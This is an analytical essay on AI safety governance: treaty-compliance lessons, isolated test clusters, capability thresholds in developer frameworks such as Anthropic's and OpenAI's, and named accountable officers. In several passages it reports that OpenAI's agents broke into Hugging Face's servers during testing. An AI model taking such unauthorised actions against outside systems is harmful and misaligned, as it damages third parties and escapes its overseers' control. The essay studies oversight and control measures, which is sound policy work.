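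If an illegal ship did get to sea, any port in a country that had joined MARPOL could detain it or turn it away without a trial, costing the owner thousands of dollars a day. Few countries ever detained a ship, and none did so for this reason before the treaty took effect in 1983.

### Do rules need help or punishment?

The tanker case bears on a wider dispute about why governments comply with treaties. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, the text is ambiguous, the country lacks the money or expertise to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than expected. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half had fully reported how much of the main ozone-depleting chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help,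 so fining them would have achieved little.

Chayes and Chayes noted that detail in a treaty creates loopholes, and that a general standard can work better if there is some confidence in the people who apply it. They also thought that most treaties can survive some violations, much as American communities accept that drivers on interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit.

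Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments may keep their treaties without enforcement because they choose to sign treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. Similarly, an orchestra that cuts its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it has switched to easier pieces.

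They illustrated the point with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other abandons the deal for a time. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the retaliation has to last longer. With the values they chose, even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

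Neither side's explanation fully fits the tankers. The discharge limit of sixty litres per mile was clear, so ambiguity was not the main problem. Crews were able to comply, because the procedure was simple and needed no new equipment. The enforcers, however, did lack capacity. Governments couldn't patrol whole oceans, and many poorer ones could inspect ships only by delegating inspections to classification societies. The long notice that owners received also fits Chayes and Chayes's point about time.

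High compliance can mean that a rule was easy to follow. That was true of crude oil washing, which largely paid for itself, but not of segregated tanks, which were expensive. Downs and colleagues attributed the high compliance with the tank rule to sanctions. Citing Mitchell's later book, they noted that a day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine.

Mitchell gave less weight to punishment. If fear of detention had been the main reason to comply, he argued, some owners would first have tested which ports would actually detain ships. Instead, they complied from the start, apparently because they did not expect a shipyard, a classification society and an insurer to all help them break the rules.

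The two accounts are compatible, because a sanction that nobody doubts rarely has to be used. But Downs and colleagues are right that visibility alone would not have been enough. Clean tanks in an oil-loading port were also easy to see, but the people who could see them had no reason to act and did nothing. The equipment rules made the evidence visible to companies and governments that did have a reason to act, and gave them the power to keep a noncompliant ship from trading.

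### A segregated test cluster

None of these scholars was writing about AI, so applying their findings to it is an inference. The White House accord's clause against hacking resembles a discharge limit. An agent could violate the clause in any of thousands of runs, and often only the developer would know.

The nearest equivalent of a segregated ballast tank would be a segregated test cluster, a group of computers with no cable or wireless link to any outside network. A developer would promise to use only such clusters to train and test models for hacking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could not have reached its servers from such a cluster, whatever they were trying to do.

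The promise could work like this:

1. Before the first test, the firm that installs the computers certifies that they have no outside connection.
2. An independent inspector checks the wiring, tries to send a signal out, seals the unused sockets and issues a certificate for that cluster.
3. The developer's insurer covers damage to other companies only while the certificate is valid.
4. Large customers, such as banks and hospitals, ask to see the certificate before they buy, which gives them a role like that of the ports.

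This rule would apply to every hacking test, however weak the model, so it would need no capability threshold. The accord's signatories could include it in the minimum internal standards they have promised, without waiting for a law.

The rule would have drawbacks. Mitchell conceded that the discharge limits were cheaper and more flexible than the tanker equipment, which may have cost more than its benefits were worth. An isolated cluster would slow researchers down, and an agent without internet access may behave differently from the one customers will use. The protection would also end at release, because most useful agents have to be online. Segregated tanks had a similar limit, since they were meant to stop routine dumping, not spills from wrecks.

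A more serious difficulty is that AI developers need the cooperation of fewer outsiders. Tanker owners had to deal with shipyards and classification societies that already existed. The largest AI developers can build their own data centres, and no inspector yet has comparable power to stop them operating. Customers could refuse to buy, but a bank that wants the best model may not ask how its developer tested it.

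The analogy is weakest where the safeguard can be changed after the inspection. Removing segregated tanks from a ship would take a shipyard and a lot of money. A technician can reconnect a test cluster with one cable, although seals and surprise visits would make that riskier. A software-only safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, is even easier to remove. The developer can switch it off or weaken it in an update without outside help, and a certificate covers only the version the inspector saw. A promise to keep such a filter running is therefore closer to a discharge limit than to an equipment rule, because the developer could break it unseen with any update.

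## What do thresholds change?

A developer can promise to run every hacking test on isolated computers without deciding how dangerous any model is. Other safeguards are too expensive to apply to every model, or would block too many legitimate requests. A threshold sets in advance when the developer has to start using them, so nobody has to argue about it in the week before a launch.

### The parts of a threshold

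A complete threshold has four parts: a named capability, a test for it, a decision about what the results mean, and a safeguard that must then be in place. If the safeguard isn't ready, development or release has to stop.

Anthropic's policy is a well-documented example. In early 2025, one of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk partly through trials with novices. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy made the final decision on whether a model had reached the threshold. Any model that had reached it needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include tighter security and classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers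 for dangerous content.

Anthropic switched these safeguards on in May 2025 without having established that any model had crossed the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who later led a rewrite of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the policy had required proof of danger first, Anthropic would have had no duty to act, so the rule for doubtful results mattered as much as the threshold.

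### Two clauses on the same risk

How much an outsider can establish depends on how the developer describes the capability. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, has a threshold for offensive cybersecurity that applies "when an AI's capabilities could facilitate cybersecurity threats, necessitating strict, proactive measures".

OpenAI's "High" level for the same risk is more specific. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI defines it as the ability either to develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

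Suppose a security researcher gets a newly released model to write a working attack on an unknown flaw in a bank's fully updated server.

| Question | G42's clause | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached the threshold? | Unclear, since even a model that drafts scam emails "could facilitate" a threat | Very probably |
| What did the developer have to do? | Take "strict, proactive measures" | Withhold the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
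| Can the researcher show a breach? | No, because almost any measure could count | Partly: if OpenAI had rated the model below High, the attack is evidence that it was wrong |

OpenAI's clause defines the capability precisely but lets OpenAI decide what safeguard is sufficient. A precise threshold also helps outsiders only if they can see whether it has been crossed. Tankers exceeded exact discharge limits for years because nobody was watching, and before a release, usually only the developer sees a model's test results.

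### Twelve frameworks compared

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared the twelve published frameworks with the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and gave them low scores. They divided their 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups and scored each framework on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". The group on thresholds covers how much risk the developer accepts, how it measures capabilities and safeguards, and whether it will stop if the safeguards fall short.

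| Developer | Overall score | Score on thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

A developer that copied the best clause on every criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 51% overall. It would score 75% on governance but only 28% on thresholds, the same as OpenAI already does. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted the good governance methods that exist, whereas good methods of setting thresholds may not exist yet.

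The scores warrant some caution. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and some of the same researchers had helped devise it. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Because the scores cover only what developers wrote, a company could score well with a threshold that is too high to catch anything.

None of the twelve developers states what probability of severe harm it would tolerate. xAI describes the harm quite precisely, as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but doesn't say whether it would accept a 1% or a 20% chance of it. No developer sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a limit on the share of attempts to trick a model that succeed.

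Many developers also choose loose wording for the most expensive steps. Most frameworks qualify pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". xAI, for example, "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges the risks "material and unjustifiable".

METR's survey of the same frameworks looks more favourable because it records whether a framework contains an element, however weakly the developer commits to it. METR credits eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, but on a similar question Stelling and colleagues gave no framework more than 50% and gave eight 25% or less. METR also credits xAI with capability thresholds, based on a passage saying that xAI "may utilize" numerical thresholds.

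xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had been more specific. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. The draft was not yet a firm commitment, and xAI may have had a good reason for the change, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for it. Google DeepMind also made a threshold vaguer. It used to cover models that could speed up AI development to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

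Several developers judge a model's risk relative to their competitors' models. Meta's threshold for stopping development applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it could stop applying if a rival released a similar model. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already available.

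When developers judge a new model's risk against models already released, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose developers take turns releasing models, each at most 5% riskier than the last. After twelve releases, the risk could be about 80% higher than at the start, even though every developer followed its own rule.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The ASL-3 safeguards are some of the best evidence that a voluntary threshold can lead a company to do more than it otherwise would. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The threshold gave a common goal to many teams with different managers and priorities. Some had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, others dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked,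 and others made sure that partners selling the models ran the same classifiers.

Karnofsky worked on the policy he is judging, but he is unsure whether the effort was worth it. He also worries that the matching security goal drew attention away from more basic protections.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still has thresholds, but crossing one no longer triggers a general duty to stop. A table lists four capabilities: helping to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, helping to make novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. For each, separate columns give Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry.

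The columns differ most on automated research. Anthropic considers that threshold reached if a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The industry column then calls for a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its development work and published risk reports.

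Anthropic still promises to delay a model this capable if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic needs time to match them. It does not promise a delay if the race is close and even one competitor is careless about the risk.

The main reason for the change is competition. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for higher thresholds. It cited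 a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. That didn't happen, partly because its test results were too ambiguous to convince anyone else. This is a good reason to doubt that thresholds can prompt others to act, but a weaker reason to drop them as an internal rule, since ambiguous results were enough for Anthropic to activate ASL-3.

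Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the change as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One objection in that discussion was that a company has not committed to pausing if it "can simply change the commitment any time". Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

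The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that from its second version, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. They came to prefer an openly weaker commitment to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. They were still concerned that releasing a dangerous model would now do less damage to the company's reputation, and that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

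Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had found manageable, and dropped the duty that might have required it to pause for years. One would expect this of a company that keeps a promise only while the burden is tolerable.

### Did the Critical threshold restrict Astra?

The "Critical" level, above High, is for capabilities that create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards for them even during development. OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that Astra might be at this level. After gathering more evidence, it concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical. OpenAI limited access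 to the strongest cyber tools and said that a broadly available version was coming soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The threshold probably influenced some of this. OpenAI reached its August conclusion only the night before announcing it. The model was not yet ready for release, but the framework already required safeguards. A company worried only about its image had little reason to volunteer such a finding so quickly, although news that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model.

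The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI a reason to be careful apart from the evidence about Astra, and OpenAI cited both in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. Anthropic also paused some of its work that month, although the February version of its policy had no threshold for hacking. A serious incident therefore seems to be enough to cause a pause.

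It is less clear why OpenAI limited access. Its framework requires sufficient safeguards but doesn't specify restricting a capability to certain customers. OpenAI might have restricted the tools anyway to avoid blame for an attack. It warned that the other safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. On the available evidence, the break-in explains the August pause at least as well as the threshold does. The threshold did not stop Astra's release, but it better explains why OpenAI publicly classified Astra and attached conditions to the release.

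### The case against fixed thresholds

Even with an exact threshold, a developer can be unsure whether a model has crossed it, because tests of dangerous capabilities are imprecise. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it can solve half of all hacking tasks of a certain difficulty. In a test with 40 such tasks, it solves 18, or 45%. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, so it could be above or below the threshold.

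Better tests take longer. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models make biological weapons more likely, but the results remained ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

An expensive threshold also gives a developer a reason to test less thoroughly. If crossing it means a year's delay, a team that tests half-heartedly saves its employer a lot of money. Karnofsky felt that such pressures were distorting Anthropic's risk assessments as the company prepared for its higher thresholds. A developer can reduce the problem by promising to test for a model's full abilities, but METR found this commitment in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

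Detailed rules go out of date as well. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for comprehensive tests every three months and a sixfold safety margin below each threshold. Anthropic relaxed both thirteen months later, after finding that testing so often left less time for thorough tests and that the science could not support a precise margin.

Thresholds also cover only foreseen dangers, and Stelling and colleagues found no developer with a clear process for discovering new kinds. Even a foreseen danger can cause harm below the highest threshold, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had placed any model at Critical. Developers may find it hard to choose the right level because, as the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted, many frameworks don't explicitly link capabilities to their likely real-world effects.

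Karnofsky concludes that developers should revise their early commitments as they learn. He helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that could later become law, and move towards agreement about the risks, none of which requires an unbreakable promise.

He thinks a rigid commitment that turns out to be wrong can do harm by taking safety staff away from more important work, encouraging people to follow its wording and ignore its purpose, and turning colleagues against safety in general. He would rather get the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain".

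This is a strong argument for revising thresholds, but it is in tension with Karnofsky's expectation that companies will work hard on safeguards because missing their own published standard would be embarrassing. Lowering a standard becomes less embarrassing as revising standards becomes more normal. Critics also distinguished adjusting a safeguard in response to new evidence, which they had expected, from removing the duty to stop, which they had not.

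### Can a threshold bind a company that may rewrite it?

Anthropic revised its policy five times between September 2023 and April 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect less than six weeks after version 3.0. An earlier revision, on 14 May 2025, came in the same month as the switch to ASL-3. It excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the threats the threshold was based on did not depend on thefts by such insiders. That may be right, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic corrected a badly designed standard or lowered it to one it could meet.

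Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The company could therefore loosen a threshold and, on the same day, release a model that the old text would have delayed.

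A threshold that a company can rewrite still constrains it when rewriting would harm the company more than complying. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, the required safeguard will take four months to build, and each month of delay does the developer 30 units of harm. Complying then does 120 units of harm. If the criticism and lost trust from rewriting the threshold would do 60, the developer rewrites it.

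If the developer has promised three months' notice before it loosens any threshold, it loses 90 while it waits. That brings its total loss from rewriting the threshold to 150, so it does better to build the safeguard. But if the safeguard would take two years, the developer would lose 720 by complying, so it still rewrites the threshold. Notice periods therefore protect thresholds whose safeguards can be built soon, as ASL-3's could. They do much less to protect a threshold that could require a pause of several years.

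Notice also gives employees, customers and officials time to object before the change takes effect. But it delays good changes too. A developer could limit the delays by requiring notice only when it loosens a threshold, though many revisions loosen some parts and tighten others, and the developer would decide how to classify each one.

Publishing reasons takes less effort and doesn't slow anything down. It helps outsiders tell whether a company is correcting its framework or weakening its commitments, which is why Stelling and colleagues contrasted Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0 with the largely unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But reasons alone are a weak restraint, because a company can nearly always find some to justify a change.

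A developer could also promise that if it revises a threshold, the old one will still apply to any model already in training. This would stop it from rewriting a threshold to suit a particular model, the most suspicious kind of revision. The developer could still correct the threshold for later models, so the promise would also fit Karnofsky's view that good policies should be hard to change for bad reasons.

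A company could delete any of these rules from its own framework, including the notice period, so the notice period would have to apply to its own removal. The company could still ignore it, but anyone could then compare the dates of the announcement and the change and see that the company had broken its commitment.

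## What does a named accountable officer change?

Even with a carefully worded threshold, someone still has to decide whether the test results are good enough, often in the last days before a launch. Naming an accountable officer is meant to make one person answer for that decision. Whether the post achieves this depends on the powers and duties that come with it.

### Duty, authority, access and something to lose

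Individual accountability has four parts, and a company can supply any of them without the rest:

- a duty to see that the company keeps the commitment
- the authority to stop a training run or a release, even if the people who want to go ahead object
- access to the board that doesn't run through the chief executive
- something to lose, such as pay, a career or a licence to work in the industry

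Suppose ten managers share responsibility for a set of safety tests, and each gets a bonus of 30 if the model launches on time. If they skip the tests, there is a 50% chance they are found out and lose 100 between them. Each manager expects to lose only 5 of the 30, so all ten prefer to skip. If one officer bears the whole 100, she expects to lose 50 and wants the tests done.

The officer also needs the power to delay a launch until the tests are done. Without it, she expects to lose 50 whatever she thinks of the tests, so her best option is to write a memo that protects her or to resign. The company can still tell reporters who is accountable, but the model launches untested.

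Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, opposed the bank's growing exposure to risky assets. In 2007, a year before Lehman collapsed, her superiors moved her to a job dealing with government. She held the right post and judged the risk correctly, but she couldn't stop the deals.

Research on other banks suggests that a risk officer's authority and access to the board matter. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) rated large US banks partly on the standing of their chief risk officers, for example whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives. Banks with higher ratings before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported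 to the board instead of the chief executive. Cautious banks may be more likely to give a risk officer power, so neither study proves that the power caused the better results.

### Where AI developers stand

Few developers' safety frameworks provide for a dedicated executive risk officer. In a December 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, nine scored 0% on this measure. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42 and Cohere scored 25% each for partial equivalents. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist.

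A company can score zero even if it has people working on safety. OpenAI had a head of safety when it scored 0%, but its framework defined no duty for that role. The table combines that assessment with a comparison by the Future of Life Institute and more recent information on Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Developer | Who decides whether to go ahead | Individual post | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, with listed duties | July 2026 |
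| OpenAI | "Leadership", on the advice of an internal safety group | Head of safety, with no final say under the framework | Framework of April 2025; post in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | None | September 2025 |
| Meta | A leadership team with unspecified members | None | July 2025 |
| xAI | Not defined | "Risk owners", not identified | August 2025 |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | No dedicated risk officer | December 2025 |
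| Nvidia | Teams with authority to intervene | None | December 2025 |

Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who would review the company's response to a dangerous model. The previous version named three internal councils, and the September 2025 version replaced their names with the phrase in the table.

OpenAI is stronger at board level, where it scored 90% on oversight because a board committee can reverse management's decisions. Below the board, the people responsible for safety changed during the summer of 2026. On 11 July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving and that the company would merge safety and research under a new vice-president. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face the same day.

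In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved its senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied this. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said that the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. That clear reporting line to one named person would matter more if OpenAI's framework gave her the power to stop a release. An executive who runs both research and safety may have that power in practice, but is also responsible for keeping research on schedule.

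### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has had this post since its first policy in 2023. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and makes one designated member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer's six listed duties are to:

1. propose changes to the policy
2. approve decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
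3. check major contracts against the policy
4. oversee how the company implements the policy, including whether it provides enough resources
5. receive and deal with reports that someone has broken the policy
6. make judgement calls about what the policy means

This covers the duty well and gives the officer considerable authority. The chief executive and the officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it should affect the company's plans. But the procedure doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. An officer with a clear veto could stop a release the chief executive wants, while one who has to reach agreement may be under pressure to give way.

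The officer also has access to the board, though the board often hears about a decision only after it has been made. Under the version in force in 2025, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received deployment decisions before the company went ahead. Now the chief executive and the officer must share their decisions "promptly" after they approve a risk report. The board and the trust must explicitly approve a decision only when it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. Williams and Freund suggested requiring board approval for every model above a certain capability level, which would take little effort and make the company more accountable.

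The policy's greatest weakness is that it sets no penalty for the officer, though it promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when a report of a breach proves true. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and complaints about the officer must be able to reach a board member. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted risk reports, so an officer who approved a bad one would have many informed critics.

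Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job is to make decisions or to challenge the people who make them. Banks usually separate these roles, because people are poor judges of their own decisions. At Anthropic, the same person approves a release, interprets the rules for it and helps propose changes to those rules. Jared Kaplan, who took over the post in October 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He would be hard to push aside in the way Antoncic was, but he would also be judging the results of research he helped lead.

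According to the Future of Life Institute, the officer oversaw the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need a comprehensive assessment because it was not "notably more capable" than earlier models. That finding may well have been right, but even if it was wrong, outsiders know whose judgement it was.

Having an officer in charge of compliance did not prevent lapses at Anthropic. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. These were small failures, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But it had taken a year to find out that its tracking was inadequate, and it reported no consequence for anyone.

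### What happened in other industries

Four older schemes also make identified people responsible for a company's conduct. The first two come with personal penalties in law.

| Post | Duty | What the person can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and finance chief under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | Certify each quarterly and annual report and answer for the internal controls behind it | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate; a year's bonuses if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts |
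| Senior managers of British banks, since 2016 | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their own area, which a written statement defines | An unlimited fine or a ban from the industry; up to seven years in prison for a reckless decision that makes the bank fail |
| Designated person ashore in shipping, since 1998 | Monitor the safety of each ship and make sure it gets enough support from land | Nothing under the shipping code itself |
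| Management representative under ISO 14001, 1996–2015 | Keep the environmental management system running and report on it to top management | Nothing under the standard |

Sarbanes-Oxley followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives claimed not to have known what their accountants were doing. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the act, companies did less to inflate their reported profits through accounting choices, a practice that had been growing more common since 1987. But they did more to inflate them through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions are legal and harder to question, but they can cost shareholders more. An AI officer who had to certify test results might similarly favour tests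 that the model was likely to pass.

The act also introduced audits of internal controls and a new regulator for auditors, so the change can't be credited to the certificates alone. A better test came just before the act, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave the heads of more than 900 large companies until August 2002 to swear that their latest accounts were accurate. If the oaths had told investors anything new, share prices should have moved. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no unusual movement. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found a rise for banks, whose accounts are harder for outsiders to check. But share prices reflect investors' beliefs, so neither result shows whether executives became more honest.

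The criminal penalty is also hard to impose. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the act, was acquitted in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew about the fraud. The rule on bonuses is easier to apply, because a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the SEC can recover an executive's bonus even if someone else committed the misconduct.

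After the 2008 crisis, British regulators found it hard to show which bank executive had been responsible for what. Under the regime that followed, each senior manager needs the regulators' approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that rule before it took effect, so regulators have to prove that a manager did not act reasonably.

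The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of survey respondents at regulated firms thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. That is encouraging, but people who work under a regulator have reasons to answer its survey favourably, and the evaluation had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime. There is still no good estimate of how much misconduct the regime has prevented.

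Regulators have imposed few penalties, but some were on senior executives. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, though he kept his job. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked many customers out of their accounts. He had relied on a supplier's assurance of readiness without checking it well enough. Because responsibilities were divided in writing, the regulator could establish that checking it was his job.

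The new post in shipping was a response to the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster. The ferry left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers on land had refused. The manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors could not identify any one senior person who was sufficiently at fault.

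The International Safety Management Code requires each shipping company to designate someone on land with "direct access to the highest level of management". This person must ensure that each ship has adequate resources, but might lack the authority to provide them if someone else controls the budget. The company can lose the document it needs to operate, but the code sets no penalty for the designated person.

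An expert group reviewed the code for the International Maritime Organization in 2005 and found clear benefits in companies that had embraced it. Much of its evidence came from voluntary questionnaires for companies and crews, which keen companies are more likely to answer. The group also evaluated the code as a whole, and no study seems to have isolated the effect of the designated person.

Research on ISO 14001 also doesn't isolate the effect of having a management representative. Potoski and Prakash's favourable results and the less favourable ones from Quebec and Mexico all concern certification as a whole. The 2015 revision dropped the requirement for a specific representative, but a before-and-after comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of that change, because the revision changed many other things too and every certified site had to adopt all of them by 2018. Top management still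 has to assign the representative's tasks to someone, and now also has to take accountability for whether the system works.

### Scapegoats, paperwork and the wrong person

That revision reflects a serious objection to naming an officer, that the responsibility belongs higher up. Once a company has an environmental representative, the chief executive can treat the environment as that person's problem. An AI developer's chief executive sets the launch date and the testing budget, so an officer who controls neither would take the blame for the chief executive's choices.

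The British regime addresses this objection by giving the chief executive a statement of responsibilities as well. Sarbanes-Oxley goes further and puts the duty directly on the chief executive. An AI company could do either. If it appoints a separate officer, the chief executive should have to sign any decision to overrule the officer and send it to the board with the officer's objection attached, so that both are answerable, but for different things.

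A named officer can also become a scapegoat. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million for the failed migration, but Abarca was the only executive they fined. Some people will think that was just, while others will think he was a convenient target. The best protection is to judge officers on whether they acted reasonably. An officer who demanded the right tests, recorded her doubts and told the board should not be punished, even if the model later causes harm. Otherwise, she has little reason to report bad news.

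But judging officers on whether they acted reasonably encourages them to produce evidence that they did, and some of that evidence will be useless. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, many chief executives ask their subordinates to sign certificates before they sign their own, so one signature can depend on dozens of others. The shipping review recommended cutting the paperwork that the safety code had created, and in 2025 the British government proposed halving the burden of the senior managers regime. An AI company could limit the problem by asking its officer to sign only a few decisions, such as a release or the start of a large training run, and to write a page of reasons for each.

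Accountable officers may be harder to recruit in AI than in banking. Only a few hundred people may understand frontier models well enough for the job, and most of them could earn more with less risk by doing research. After Sarbanes-Oxley, US companies had to spend more on directors' pay and insurance. AI companies can afford to do the same, but they may have more trouble finding someone who is both expert and independent, because many of the experts own shares in the companies they would have to restrain.

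### If no law can punish the officer

An officer faces no prison term, fine or ban for breaching a voluntary framework. Her employer can dismiss her or withhold her pay, but it can also forgive her, especially if she approved a profitable launch that everyone wanted. She therefore risks less from a breach than a British bank manager does.

A company can partly make up for this by reducing what the officer gains from a launch. In the example of the ten managers, she needed an expected loss of more than 30 to outweigh her bonus. If her pay doesn't depend on launch dates or the company's short-term revenue, an expected loss of 5 is enough, and the damage to her reputation could easily be that large. A founder with a large stake gains from a launch even without a bonus, but the company could stop her from selling shares until several years after she leaves.

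The bank studies give some reason to think that appointing a responsible officer can help even without a special legal penalty. Before 2008, a US bank's chief risk officer faced no personal fine just for letting the bank take on too much risk. Banks still seem to have fared better when that officer had high standing and reported to the board. If those arrangements caused the better results, authority and access to the board can provide much of the benefit.

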